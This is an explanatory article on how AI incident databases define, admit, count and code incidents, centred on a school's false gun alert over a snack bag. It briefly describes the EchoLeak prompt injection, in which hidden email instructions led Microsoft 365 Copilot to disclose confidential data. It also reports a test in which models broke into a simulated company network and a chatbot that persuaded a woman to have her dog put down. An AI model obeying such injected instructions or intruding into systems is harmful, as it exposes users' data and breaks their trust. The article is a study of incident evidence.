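# Documented AI incidents as evidence about real-world failures and ethics

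## What an AI incident record is and what it is compared with

An AI incident is an event in which a deployed AI system reportedly contributed to harm or, under some definitions, nearly did. Examples include a lawyer filing a brief that cites court decisions a chatbot made up, a police officer using a licence-plate reader to track a woman he is dating, and a robotaxi blocking an ambulance. Several organisations collect public reports of such events in databases, and researchers study them to learn how AI systems fail and how people use them.

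Anyone who wants to know those two things can read reports of what went wrong, interview people who build AI systems or work with them, send out a survey, read the risk statements that companies publish, study the usage data they release, or test a system before its public release. The answers differ, partly because different people produce them at different stages of a system's life, and incident records are handled by the most people. It therefore helps to know how each kind of evidence is produced.

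### Why anyone started collecting

The AI Incident Database (AIID) is modeled on aviation, where investigators file crashes and close calls in a shared database. McGregor (2020) introduced the AIID in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, arguing that companies kept making the same mistakes with AI because they had no shared record of earlier ones. McGregor partly credits aviation's record-keeping for an 81-fold fall in deaths per passenger mile since 1970. In one of McGregor's examples, a product manager planning a recommendation system for children could look up Incident 1, in which YouTube Kids recommended inappropriate videos, and write requirements to prevent a repeat.

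McGregor took another idea from computer security, where the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list numbers each publicly known software flaw so that everyone working on it can refer to the same thing. The AIID numbers incidents for the same reason.

The comparison with aviation does not extend to how incidents are collected. US law requires the aviation industry to report its accidents and incidents, but no such duty covered AI when the AI Incident Database (AIID) began. According to the AIID's *Initial Collection Methodology*, a research assistant, Sam Yoon, started from links that two earlier collectors had assembled, drew search terms from them, and opened the promising results on the first three pages of Google. Yoon left out cases that were hypothetical or academic, or that had done no real harm. The AIID's editors therefore describe the result as a collection of "public incidents",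 the ones notorious enough for the popular or research press to have covered them.

### From an event to a record

In August 2026, the Australian broadcaster ABC ran a story about an AI scribe, a program that listens to a medical appointment and writes the notes, that had falsely added to a patient's record that she used psychedelic mushrooms. A month later, the front page of the AI Incident Database (AIID), *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*, listed the story as Incident 1695.

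Somebody has to notice the harm and connect it to an AI system. A patient can do that by reading her own file, but a job applicant may never find out that a ranking program put him at the bottom of the pile. Companies run automated monitors over their own systems, but these miss some incidents. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of the production incidents. They add that when a harm is spread thinly over many people, the company may be unable to detect it unless someone affected reports it.

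The event then has to become public, for example when the patient talks to a journalist, a victim sues, or a regulator publishes a notice. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) uses the term "citizen reporting" for systems in which the public, journalists and watchdog groups do the reporting. The AI Incident Database (AIID) works this way. Anyone may submit a link, and the AIID asks people to submit an event even if they doubt that it qualifies. Some newer laws require companies to report certain severe events to the authorities, but the public collections still rely mostly on journalism. *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice* (2026), a set of workshop slides from Carnegie Mellon University, suggests a mandatory repository under federal oversight. It would supply first-hand, validated reports that somebody could investigate, which news stories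 seldom provide.

Next comes admission. At the AIID a human editor decides, and Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, set out the test as five questions:

- Is there a specific event, as opposed to a trend or a general risk?
- Can the editor identify an AI system, even if nobody knows the exact model?
- Did the system help to cause the event?
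- Was there harm, or a credible near miss, beyond ordinary inconvenience?
- Does at least one source support the essentials?

To decide whether an AI system contributed to a harm, editors use a rough "but-for" check, asking whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system. The system need not be the only cause or the main one, and it need not have malfunctioned. A scam that uses a cloned voice counts, for example, even though the cloning tool worked properly. Incident records therefore show how people use AI as well as how it fails.

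The guide's worked examples show that whether an event counts as an incident depends largely on its consequences. A made-up court citation is an incident if a lawyer files it, but only a product error if a colleague catches it in draft. A chatbot outage that thousands of users complain about is out of scope unless it did some documented damage. A leak of employee data from a company's AI programme is also out of scope if a failure of ordinary access controls caused it. Editors record public allegations without judging whether the sources are right, which is why the titles so often include "reportedly" and "allegedly". Even so, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) reviewed more than 750 incidents in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* and concluded that some uncertainty about what happened is unavoidable.

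The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, uses software to make the same decision. Its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) draws on Event Registry, a service that processes over 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same occurrence into "events". According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, about 1,000 AI-related events arrive daily. A small language model, GPT-4o mini, reads each event's summary and filters out those that look irrelevant. A larger one, GPT-4o, sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated news. The models then classify the individual articles in the same way, and the majority classification decides the event's category. For example, if the summary suggested an incident but two of three articles describe a hazard, the event becomes a hazard. Another model uses three articles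 to write the title, the summary and the details of who suffered what harm.

Several reports may concern one event, so the AIID separates the report (a source document) from the incident (the editors' short account of what happened) and links each report to an incident. By 2020, its Incident 3, the crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX 8, had 18 reports. Editors normally add reports of a later lawsuit, fine or apology to the original incident. If a similar harm happens again with the same system and for similar reasons, they can file it as a "variant". They also have to decide whether a disinformation campaign is one incident or many. The guide lets them record both the campaign and a particular episode within it, provided the episode has distinct details such as its own date and victim.

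AIM groups articles by how similar their text is. For each new event, software finds the ten closest existing summaries, and a language model decides whether any of them describes the same event. The pipeline adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later ones are likely to become a separate event. A lawsuit can therefore be recorded separately from the harm that led to it. When New Mexico sued xAI over sexual images that its chatbot Grok had allegedly generated, AIM added an incident dated 1 December 2026, the time of the lawsuit. An AIID editor would have looked for an existing record of the images and added the lawsuit to it.

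Finally, a coder follows a coding scheme to label the incident with categories such as the type of harm or the cause of failure. At first people did this, but language models now do some of it. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) compared eight models with two expert reviewers on reports from the AIID.

### Three definitions and one near miss

All this depends on what "incident" means, and there is no agreed definition. In aviation, the word means a close call. McGregor explains that a small cockpit fire is an "incident" if the crew quickly puts it out, but an "accident" if it burns someone. The AI databases use "incident" for the harm itself, and they disagree about whether it also covers close calls.

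The AIID defines an incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event to people, property ..." in which an AI system is implicated. A near harm is a chain of events that the system helped start and that could easily have ended in harm if something independent of the system had not interrupted it.

The OECD defines an AI incident as any event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four kinds of harm: injury or damage to health; disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of human rights or of legal duties that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights; or harm to property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm but has not is a hazard. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* bases this distinction on whether the harm is actual or potential.

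AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) is an independent public repository. Under its definition, which Sidhu and colleagues reproduce, an incident is a sudden event that has become public and amounts to an emergency, crisis, loss or disruption. The harm may be actual or potential.

Suppose a delivery robot that steers by camera misreads a kerb and rolls towards a small child. A passer-by pulls the child away, nobody gets hurt, and the local paper runs the story. An AIID editor would accept this as an incident because someone outside the system prevented a likely injury. The OECD's definition would make it a hazard, not an incident. AIAAIC's wording would allow it if the editor judged those few seconds to be an emergency. A researcher counting "AI incidents" would therefore find this event in the AIID but not among the OECD's incidents, even if everyone agreed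 on the facts.

Small changes to the story can again change which collections include it. If the robot's own sensors detected the child and stopped the wheels, the AIID's editors would usually leave the story out because a built-in safeguard worked. If no newspaper had reported it, it would most likely be missing from all three collections. Real reports are also hard to classify. In one early set of coded incidents from the AI Incident Database, coders found harm in 41 and a near miss in 15, and marked 44 as unclear or unknown.

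The OECD's hazard category also covers much more than close calls. The newest entries in the OECD's *AIM* on 1 December 2026 included a warning from Denmark's central bank about AI and financial stability, and a former OpenAI researcher's forecast of a collapse in asset prices. The AIID has a separate category, the "issue", for harms that have not yet occurred or been detected. McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) explained in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* that submissions describing a risk without an event had accumulated in the review queue for two years because the AIID's definition of an incident was "eventy". An OECD hazard may therefore correspond to an AIID incident (the robot) or at most to an AIID issue (the central bank's warning), so adding or dropping a category does not convert one database's totals into the other's.

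The two also differ over what counts as AI involvement. On the same day, AIM listed farmland loss and water pollution from building and running data centres as an incident. The label is defensible because the OECD's definition covers indirect effects and the development of AI systems. An editor applying the AIID's guide would probably have rejected it, because the guide requires that the AI component itself help to cause the harm.

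### How large the collections are

In September 2026 the newest entry on the AIID's front page was Incident 1697. This number is an identifier, not a count of incidents. When editors find that two records describe the same event, they retire one number and redirect it to the other. They may also remove a record if the evidence that AI was involved is discredited. The AIID therefore probably contains somewhat fewer live incidents than the highest number in use.

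The numbers also follow the order in which editors add incidents, which can be far from the order of events. A local television story from October 2022, about a Kansas police lieutenant who used licence-plate readers to follow his estranged wife, became Incident 1690 in September 2026. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, reported 148 new numbers for May to July 2026, up from 109 in the previous roundup, for February to April. The increase may partly reflect how Atherton searched rather than a rise in harm. At least 15 of the 148 concern Kosovo, because Atherton came across reports of manipulated election videos there and then searched back through the local press for other incidents. Atherton warns readers against taking such clusters as a measure of how often harms occurred.

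The OECD's AIM is more than ten times as large as the AIID. It held about 18,935 incidents and hazards when its newest entries were dated 10 November 2026, and about 19,533 when they were dated 1 December, a gain of roughly 28 a day. The OECD's methodology page gives the daily intake as around 10 in one place and an average of 30 in another, and the growth fits the second figure. Much of the difference in size comes from automation and the inclusion of hazards. Late articles that enter as new events also inflate AIM's total by an unknown amount.

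The size of AIAAIC's collection is harder to determine. People edit it, and it accepts submissions from the public. AIAAIC describes it as covering "incidents and controversies" involving AI, algorithms and automation, so its scope is wider than AI, and a controversy need not involve an event of the kind the AIID records. The research blog beSpacific reproduced an early version of that description in *AI, algorithmic, and automation incidents and controversies*. That version gave the size as more than 1,000 entries, an old figure that serves only as a minimum.

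### Interviews and pre-deployment tests

Expert interviews start from people instead of events. Researchers pick participants who know a kind of system at first hand, such as engineers, auditors, regulators, or nurses who use a triage tool every day. They usually work from a list of open questions but depart from it to follow up on interesting answers, then transcribe the conversations and sort the responses into themes. The evidence consists of what participants remember, believe and are willing to tell. Researchers choose when to collect it, which may be before a system's release or years after a failure. Interviews can cover more than incidents, including how a team makes decisions, what participants worry about, and which faults they fixed before anyone outside noticed. Surveys put fixed questions to more people, but researchers can't follow up on surprising answers.

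Pre-deployment testing produces evidence about a system before the public uses it. The developer usually runs the tests, sometimes with outside specialists or a government institute. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. In red-teaming, testers try to make the system misbehave. In a trial, a limited group of users works with the system under observation. Sidhu and colleagues describe such assessments as checks for failures that testers anticipate, under conditions that testers control. The result is a score or a transcript of how the system responded to a particular request. The AIID's editors keep this material separate from incidents because their rules exclude failures that occur only in testing. AIM's software separates the two less consistently. One of its entries for 1 December 2026 combines a British test, in which OpenAI's GPT-6 models broke into a simulated company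 network, with real intrusions into Canadian government systems as a single incident.

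## How incident reports are coded

Before researchers can count incidents, coders have to turn the written reports into data using a coding scheme, also called a codebook. Sidhu and colleagues divide the main schemes into those that classify what harm occurred and those that classify why it occurred. The same event can be coded quite differently under the two types, as a case from a school near Baltimore shows.

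### A bag of chips outside a school

On the evening of 20 October 2025, a student named Taki Allen was eating Doritos with friends outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. The school's cameras were connected to Omnilert's Gun Detect, a program that searches video for objects resembling firearms. The program flagged the Doritos bag as a gun. Armed police arrived, handcuffed and searched Allen, and found no weapon.

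The program's alert passed through several people before it reached the police. According to *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026), Omnilert's staff normally review any alert above a set threshold and pass it to school security, and school officials then decide whether to involve the police. Baltimore County Public Schools' *Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the times for that evening. The alert went out at 7:04. By 7:06 two school safety officials and a police liaison had reviewed and cancelled it. At 7:17 the principal nevertheless reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct because it was after school hours. The first officer arrived at 7:23.

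The program made a mistake, and people caught it within two minutes. But the principal, who called for help, had not seen the cancellation notice, a state inspector later found, according to WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*.

### What harm occurred

Georgetown's CSET built the best-known scheme for coding harm. *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) requires four elements: an entity, a harm or potential harm to that entity, an AI system, and a direct link between the harm and the system's behaviour. The link is direct if the harm would have been avoided without the system or if the system had behaved differently. Coders then classify the harm as tangible if an outsider could observe and verify it, and as intangible otherwise.

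CSET adapted this framework for the AIID. In its version, tangible harm covers physical injury (even scraped skin), financial loss and physical damage. Coders look for only three types of intangible harm: detrimental content such as hate speech, differential treatment based on a protected characteristic, and harm to rights or democratic norms. Hoffmann and Frase chose these partly because coders can assess them with reasonable certainty. They acknowledged that psychological harm also mattered, but left it for a possible later edition.

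Under these rules, the Kenwood case passes the direct-link test, since nobody would have called the police without the alert. Early reports mention no injury, so there is no tangible harm event. CSET uses the label "near miss" where only luck or an unusual intervention prevented harm. One coder might apply it because armed officers were confronting a teenager, while another might think that a stretch. The detention fits under harm to rights. Differential treatment is harder to decide. The state inspector found no bias, but *Omnilert*, a Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law page about the lawsuit that followed, stresses that the students were Black. The rules have no category for a boy's fear at being handcuffed by police over a snack.

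CSET's coders also record how much autonomy the system had. Gun Detect would count as "human-in-the-loop", meaning the system gives a cue and a person must approve any action. That label describes the design correctly, but a researcher counting human-in-the-loop incidents might take Kenwood as evidence that human reviewers miss the machine's errors, even though the reviewers caught this one.

MIT designed its domain taxonomy for AI risks in general, and others now apply it to incidents. It sorts cases into seven domains and 24 subdomains. Software assigned the subdomain "lack of capability or robustness" to *Incident 1250*, the AI Incident Database's record of the Kenwood case. Sidhu and colleagues class this taxonomy as harm-oriented, yet the label describes a weakness of the program. It does not record what happened to Allen, so a lawyer searching the domain labels for wrongful detentions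 would not find his case.

MIT's researchers also rate the severity of each incident on a separate scale, set out in the *Harm Taxonomy*. They began with ten categories based on CSET's and added psychological harm, epistemic harm, and child sexual exploitation and abuse. An earlier MIT page still lists ten. Allen's distress had no category of its own in the older version but now falls under psychological harm. Anyone comparing totals over time needs to know whether MIT recoded old incidents after adding the new categories.

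The OECD's monitor, AIM, labelled the same event with two types of harm, psychological harm and harm to human or fundamental rights. A language model also wrote a short justification for each news article, and these justifications differ in their details even though the articles all concern one arrest. In the OECD's *AI Gun Detection System Mistakes Snack Bag for Weapon* (2025), one justification mentions physical as well as psychological harm, another adds harm to the community, and a third emphasizes disruption at the school.

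### Why it occurred

MIT's causal taxonomy classifies incidents by which entity caused the problem, whether the outcome was intentional, and when in the system's life the problem arose. The Kenwood labels are AI, unintentional and post-deployment. Hoffmann and Frase note that the AIID is likely to underrepresent incidents that occur before deployment, so the timing label probably separates few cases. The entity label is more troublesome because it identifies the entity "presented as the main cause", which means the coder records how the reports assign responsibility. Journalists blamed the AI in most headlines, and the data omit the principal, the missed notice and the police.

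*A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2022) describes the Goals, Methods, and Failures scheme (GMF), in which coders record what an AI system was for, how it worked and which technical faults led to the harm. Reports nearly always give the goal but often omit the method and seldom explain the fault. Coders therefore mark each label "known" if they are nearly certain of it and "potential" if they only think it likely.

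Annotators assign the uncertain labels in stages. They first identify the system's goal and look up earlier incidents with the same goal. Those incidents, together with expert knowledge, suggest which methods the system probably used. The annotators then narrow the set to incidents with similar methods and use these to infer the likely faults. This procedure makes good use of limited evidence, but a mistaken guess about an early incident can influence later labels. Annotators attach the passages they relied on and explain their reasoning so that others can check their guesses.

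For Kenwood, an annotator would code "weapon detection" as a known goal and an image-recognition neural network as a potential method, since the news reports do not describe the model. The fault would also be potential. The training images may have included too few crumpled bags, or the evening light may have made the picture hard to read. In the first 41 incidents that Pittaras and McGregor's annotators coded, 51.32% of all labels were "potential".

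GMF cannot record the missed cancellation because it covers only technical causes. Paeth and colleagues point out that this fits badly with a database that also includes harm without any technical failure, such as the deliberate use of deepfakes. Kenwood is arguably a borderline case. School officials said at the time that Omnilert was working as intended, The Baltimore Banner reported. That could be true, since a detector that sends doubtful images to human reviewers will produce some false alerts by design. The alert over the bag of chips may have been a fault in the program or an acceptable error that the school handled badly. Which it was depends on how often such alerts occur, and the news reports do not establish that.

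CSET has since begun to examine causes as well as harms. CSET's *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* draws on more than 200 coded incidents to identify six ways harm comes about, some intentional and some not.

*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes Kenwood among 1,331 incidents involving children. It codes the harm to the student as a loss of rights and freedoms, the harm to society as an erosion of due process, and the cause as a general failure of robustness and reliability.

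The table compares these results. The AIID's record has only MIT's labels, so the CSET and GMF rows show the labels that those schemes' written rules imply.

| Scheme | Label for the Kenwood case | What the label leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| CSET harm scheme for the AIID | Harm to rights; possibly a near miss for injury | Psychological harm |
| MIT domain taxonomy | Lack of capability or robustness | What happened to the student |
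| MIT causal taxonomy | AI; unintentional; post-deployment | The human decisions after the alert |
| GMF | Weapon detection (known); image-recognition model and its fault (potential) | Every non-technical cause |
| OECD's AIM | Psychological harm; harm to rights | The cause, beyond a free-text comment |
| Jiao and colleagues | Loss of rights; erosion of due process; robustness failure | Contributing causes |

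### Where the categories come from

Some of these differences come from how researchers built the codebooks. Researchers who build a codebook deductively fix the categories in advance, usually from theory or an earlier scheme, while those who build one inductively create the categories as they read the reports.

MIT's domain taxonomy is deductive when applied to incidents, because its categories already existed. This makes it easy to compare incidents with other lists of risks, but coders have to put each case in the closest existing category. GMF is more inductive. Its annotators work through small batches of incidents and may add a tag whenever the existing ones don't fit. This makes incidents involving new technology easier to code, but a tag added for the fortieth incident will be missing from the first thirty-nine unless the annotators recheck them.

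Many projects combine existing categories with new ones drawn from the incidents. Jiao and colleagues took their broad categories from schemes designed with adults in mind, then coded a trial set and found that some of the children's cases did not fit. They added narrower types, including sexualisation, compulsive use and dependency. Several other types in their final codebook, such as stigmatisation and impersonation of an individual child, matched no incidents. An empty category may mean that the harm is rare, that journalists don't report it, or that coders put such cases in other categories.

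### One cause or several

GMF's annotators may give an incident as many labels as they think it needs, and they listed an average of 3.78 technical causes per incident for the first 41 incidents. Jiao and colleagues allowed one main cause per incident, the "most proximal", meaning the mechanism most directly implicated in the harm.

When each incident gets a single label, the totals add up to the number of incidents, which makes them easy to report. With multiple labels, percentages can add up to well over 100, so reading them as shares of a whole gives the wrong answer. But a single label leaves out most of what happened. Jiao and colleagues noted that the lack of human confirmation before an armed response contributed to the Kenwood incident, but they counted the case only as a technical failure, not as a failure of oversight.

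Which cause was most proximal is also debatable. The false detection came 19 minutes before the police arrived, and the principal's call came six minutes before. If "proximal" means closest to the harm in the chain of events, the call fits better, and a coder could reasonably have chosen "inadequate oversight" from the same codebook. If it means the error without which nothing else would have happened, the false detection fits better. A codebook needs to settle this with examples, because otherwise two careful coders can apply the same rule and reach different answers.

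### One incident or many

In November 2025 Omnilert's system reportedly raised a false gun alert at another high school, in Parkville, and staff moved students elsewhere. The AIID lists this separately as Incident 1267, with a cross-reference to Kenwood. A separate record is defensible because moving students is a much milder harm than handcuffing one, as happened at Kenwood, though the editors could perhaps have filed it as a variant of that incident.

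The number of victims is uncertain too. Early reports described one student in handcuffs, but the students' lawsuit, filed on 17 November 2026, alleges that police handcuffed and searched four. Depending on the unit and the source, a researcher could count one faulty product, two false alerts, or one or four handcuffed teenagers.

Paeth and colleagues call such difficulties structural ambiguities, because they come from forcing events into separate records and would remain even if everyone knew all the facts. Some concern when an incident began and ended. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, a discriminatory algorithm contributed to false accusations of fraud against thousands of families. It is unclear when the algorithm entered the process, and hard to say when the harm ended, since some children went into foster care. The AIID has one record for the whole affair. A database could equally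 well count each family as a separate incident, which would add thousands to its total.

Repeated failures are also hard to code. A popular chatbot may make the same kind of mistake with thousands of people, and cars with the same software may crash repeatedly for different reasons. Paeth and colleagues contrast a Tesla that braked unexpectedly on a highway with one that misread a sign. Reports often lack the technical detail needed to tell such crashes apart, so Incident 711 covers a federal investigation that followed more than a dozen fatal accidents.

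Sometimes harm is spread so widely that no individual victim stands out. Incident 348 concerns a finding that YouTube recommended videos about election fraud more often to people who already doubted the result. These recommendations may have damaged public debate, but it is hard to show that they injured any particular viewer. The AIID's editors accept such cases, and a table counts each as one incident, the same as a case that affected one person.

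### Measuring agreement between coders

If labels depend so much on judgement, researchers need to know whether two people would choose the same ones. The usual test is to have them code the same reports separately, before they discuss any disagreements. The simple percentage of matches is misleading, because coders who guessed would also match some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

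Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Suppose two coders, Ann and Ben, read 20 reports and classify each cause as technical or organisational. Both choose "technical" for 8 reports and "organisational" for 6. Ann alone chooses "technical" for another 2, and Ben alone does for the remaining 4. They agree on 14 of 20 reports, so the observed agreement, $p_o$, is 0.70.

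Ann chose "technical" for 10 reports (0.50) and Ben for 12 (0.60). If they had assigned labels at random but at these rates, both would have chosen "technical" 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.30 of the time and "organisational" 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.20 of the time. The agreement expected by chance, $p_e$, is therefore 0.50, and kappa is (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40, which means their 70% agreement is 40% of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

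The correction lowers kappa more when a label is rare. For example, two coders might read 100 reports and both find a death in 2 and no death in 90, while each finds a death in 4 others where the other coder does not. They agree 92% of the time, but kappa is only about 0.29 because nearly all the agreement comes from reports where there was obviously no death.

Krippendorff's alpha works similarly but is calculated from disagreement. It equals 1 minus the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected by chance. It can handle more than two coders and missing labels. For Ann and Ben, who disagreed on 30% of reports against about 51% expected by chance, alpha is about 0.41. Unlike ordinary kappa, a version of alpha for ordered scales treats confusing neighbouring severity levels as a smaller error than confusing opposite ends of the scale.

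Krippendorff's convention is that researchers may draw firm conclusions when alpha, a measure of agreement between coders, is above 0.80, and tentative ones when it is between 0.67 and 0.80. These thresholds are rules of thumb that depend on what is at stake. An average across categories may also be high even if the coders hardly agreed on one of them.

### Why causes are harder to code

Coders tend to agree more about harms than about causes. Jiao and colleagues reported an alpha of 0.73 for harm categories and 0.67 for failure modes. The gap is small, but there are good reasons to expect one. They also reported a kappa of 0.58 for flags marking a plausible worst case.

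Journalists usually describe the harm, because it is the reason for the story, but they seldom know the cause. Developers rarely publish technical details, and identifying a cause also requires judging what would have happened otherwise. Paeth and colleagues distinguish information that is unavailable to an outsider from information that nobody can obtain, for instance because a company never kept the logs or someone destroyed them. Mandatory reporting could help only with the first kind. Coders also usually have several causes to choose from, and some categories overlap. Jiao and colleagues' coders had particular trouble separating improper use from malicious use, which requires guessing someone's motives.

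Harms are not always easy to code, however. CSET's annotators agreed most about deaths and disagreed more often about intangible harm. In one case, an automated camera at a Scottish football match kept following a referee's bald head instead of the ball. Some people would say this disappointed viewers, and others would say it caused emotional distress. Paeth and colleagues report that CSET reduced such variation by refining its definitions and examples but could not remove it, partly because annotators brought their own cultural and personal experience to the task.

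How well coders can classify an incident depends mostly on whether the answer is in the text of the report. A broken arm is usually described there, but humiliation and flaws in the training data usually are not.

### What an investigator of an AI agent needs

Press reports are even less adequate when the system is an agent, a program that carries out tasks by using tools such as a browser, an email account or a payment service. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) groups the causes of incidents into three categories. System factors arise in development and include the training data, the developer's standing instructions and the code around the model. Contextual factors arise from the task and its surroundings, such as a vague request, excessive permissions or a web page with hostile instructions. Cognitive errors are visible flaws in how the agent handled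 the task: missing an input, misinterpreting it, choosing badly or carrying out a reasonable plan incorrectly. The term "cognitive" here does not imply that agents think as people do.

EchoLeak was a security flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers discovered and Microsoft fixed. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that led the assistant to disclose confidential data, without the user doing anything. The public advisories describe the attack but don't explain why it worked. The model may have failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's requests, or it may have distinguished them and followed them anyway. These two failures would need different fixes, and outsiders can't tell which one occurred.

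According to Ezell and colleagues, an investigator would need three kinds of material:

- **Activity logs:** the instructions the agent received, the pages and messages it read, its written reasoning, its actions and the time of each.
- **System documentation and access:** the exact version and settings, a history of recent changes and, in serious cases, access to the system to re-create the event.
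- **Tool information:** which tools the agent had, what they allowed it to do, how it got access, what they returned and what errors occurred.

The AIID and AIM contain almost none of this because they rely on news articles. Even full logs have limits, since an agent's written reasoning does not always reflect how it reached a decision. Logs also expire. In 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and longer when it detected a violation of its rules. Under agreements with some business customers, it stored nothing. The Kenwood students sued almost 13 months after their encounter with the police. If someone began investigating an agent's actions that late, the logs might already be gone.

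Incidents are also harder to code when several agents share the work. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) lists possible origins of an incident in which one agent delegates a task to another: the agent that started the process, the data it passed on, a malicious helper or tool, faulty communication between agents, or how the agents were deployed. A coder with only MIT's entity label would mark all of these "AI" or "human" and leave out the specific origin, which an engineer needs to know.

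### Language models as coders

Coding reports by hand is slow. By 2024, coders had applied CSET's harm scheme to 214 of the more than 750 incidents in the AIID, and GMF to 188. Language models can code the rest quickly. MIT's tracker uses a pipeline, built and run by the company Arcola AI, in which a model reads the AIID's raw reports and rates each incident from "negligible" to "catastrophic" in each of the 13 harm categories.

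MIT acknowledges several limits. The reports vary in quality, voluntary reporting biases the sample, and some labels will differ from those experts would choose. "Negligible" also includes incidents with no reported harm of that type, so readers cannot tell slight harm from none. The scale rates each incident separately, so it misses harms that build up across many incidents, such as lost jobs. MIT advises readers to treat patterns in the data as indicative and to check them with further analysis.

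MIT states that the model agrees with an expert consensus about as well as two independent experts agree with each other. It gives no kappa on the tracker's pages but promises an article. The comparison is reasonable, but its value depends on how well the experts agree. If their kappa is only 0.67 on a question about causes, a model that matches them supports tentative conclusions at best. MIT also improved the tool by spot-checking its mistakes, so a fair test would need incidents not used for those corrections.

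A language model's consistency can also be mistaken for confirmation. AIM's entry for Kenwood contains more than 30 articles, and the model classified one after another as describing an AI incident, usually because a "malfunction" had led to harm. It did so even for an article headlined "Official: Human error, not AI gun detection system, led to incident", where its explanation mentioned human error but called the system's malfunction pivotal. That may be a fair reading of the OECD's definition, but 30 matching verdicts are much weaker evidence than matching verdicts from 30 independent coders would be, because one model produced them all and many of the articles repeat the same few facts.

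### Agreement on a report that is wrong

Kappa and alpha measure whether coders read a report in the same way, not whether the report is true. One of the three news stories in the AIID's record, from the *Guardian*, opens by stating that the AI system mistook the bag for a firearm and "called local police". But according to the school district's timeline, the principal alerted the school's officer, who called the precinct.

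If two coders relied on that opening sentence to answer CSET's question about autonomy, both would probably choose "human-out-of-the-loop", the level at which no person is involved. Both would be wrong despite their perfect agreement, and a language model that had learned from their answers would repeat the error across many reports.

The same risk affects contributing causes. Jiao and colleagues' note about a missing human confirmation step is accurate if it means that nobody had to confirm the alert before calling the police, but the timeline contradicts it if it means that nobody checked the alert. The distinction matters for preventing a repeat, because adding another reviewer won't help if the principal doesn't see the cancellation notice.

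Unlike adding coders, adding evidence helps here. The AI Incident Database's *Report 6321* (2025), another of the three stories, mentioned that safety officials had quickly determined there was no weapon, so a coder who read all three would have had reason to doubt the *Guardian*'s version. Later documents can settle such conflicts if somebody adds them and revises the labels. GMF lets editors make such revisions by upgrading a "potential" cause to "known" or downgrading it. However, the AIID's record of Kenwood is based on three news stories from 2025 and does not include the inspector's report.

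## What incident collections show about systems and users

Researchers who code several hundred incident reports usually want to know what harm AI did, who suffered it and what went wrong. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed count for generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, audio or video. Most of the incidents it covers involved a problem with how somebody used the system, and most of the harm fell on people who were not using it.

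### 499 incidents with generative AI

Li and colleagues pooled the AIID and AIAAIC and manually selected the incidents in which a generative system was at fault. They left out the OECD's AIM because software curates it and its definition of an incident is broader. Of the 499 incidents they selected, 219 involved text, 93 images, 76 video and 49 audio, and the other 62 involved more than one of these.

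Two researchers trained together on a tenth of the reports, coded the rest separately and settled their disagreements by discussion. They started with categories from earlier taxonomies, revised them as they read, and ended up with 41 types of harm and 14 failure modes. They could assign each incident up to two harms, up to two harmed parties and every failure mode that applied, so the counts add up to more than 499.

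The largest category of harm was "autonomy", with 178 cases. The name is misleading because nearly all of these cases involved impersonation or identity theft (108) or the loss of copyright or rights over one's likeness (69). Political and economic harm was second with 106 cases, 95 of them political manipulation or interference, and misinformation was third with 84. Another 52 cases involved lost money and 46 involved sexualisation. Physical harm was rare, with nine cases, five of them deaths.

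Li and colleagues sorted the failure modes by the stage at which they arise:

| Stage | Incidents | Most common failure modes |
|---|---|---|
| Use | 301 | Malicious use (198); undisclosed or unwelcome use (80) |
| Development and evaluation | 118 | Hallucination (56); failure to fit the norms of the context (36) |
| Design | 112 | Problematic collection and use of data (86); poor training data (25) |
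| Release | 9 | Uses the developer failed to anticipate (6) |

Most malicious use involved deepfakes, which are realistic fakes of a person's face or voice. Criminals used them to impersonate executives and defraud companies, and others used them to spread false stories about politicians or to make pornography of people without their knowledge. "Undisclosed or unwelcome use" covers AI output where people expected human work, such as a student's essay. Hallucinations, which are false statements presented as fact, were a common failure among text generators. Malicious use was the most common failure for every other kind of output.

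Li and colleagues separated harm to users, the people who deliberately interacted with the system, from harm to everyone else. All but one of the autonomy harms affected people or organisations other than the user, and all but one of the political and economic harms affected society. Reputational damage was the only category that tended to affect users, developers or the companies running the system. Harm to users usually came from hallucinations, while harm to others usually came from malicious or unwelcome use.

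These totals include both harms that happened and harms the coders assumed. If a report didn't make clear whether any harm had occurred, the coders imagined the worst case and coded that. In one incident, a chatbot persuaded a woman to have her dog put down, and the coders assumed that this was the wrong decision.

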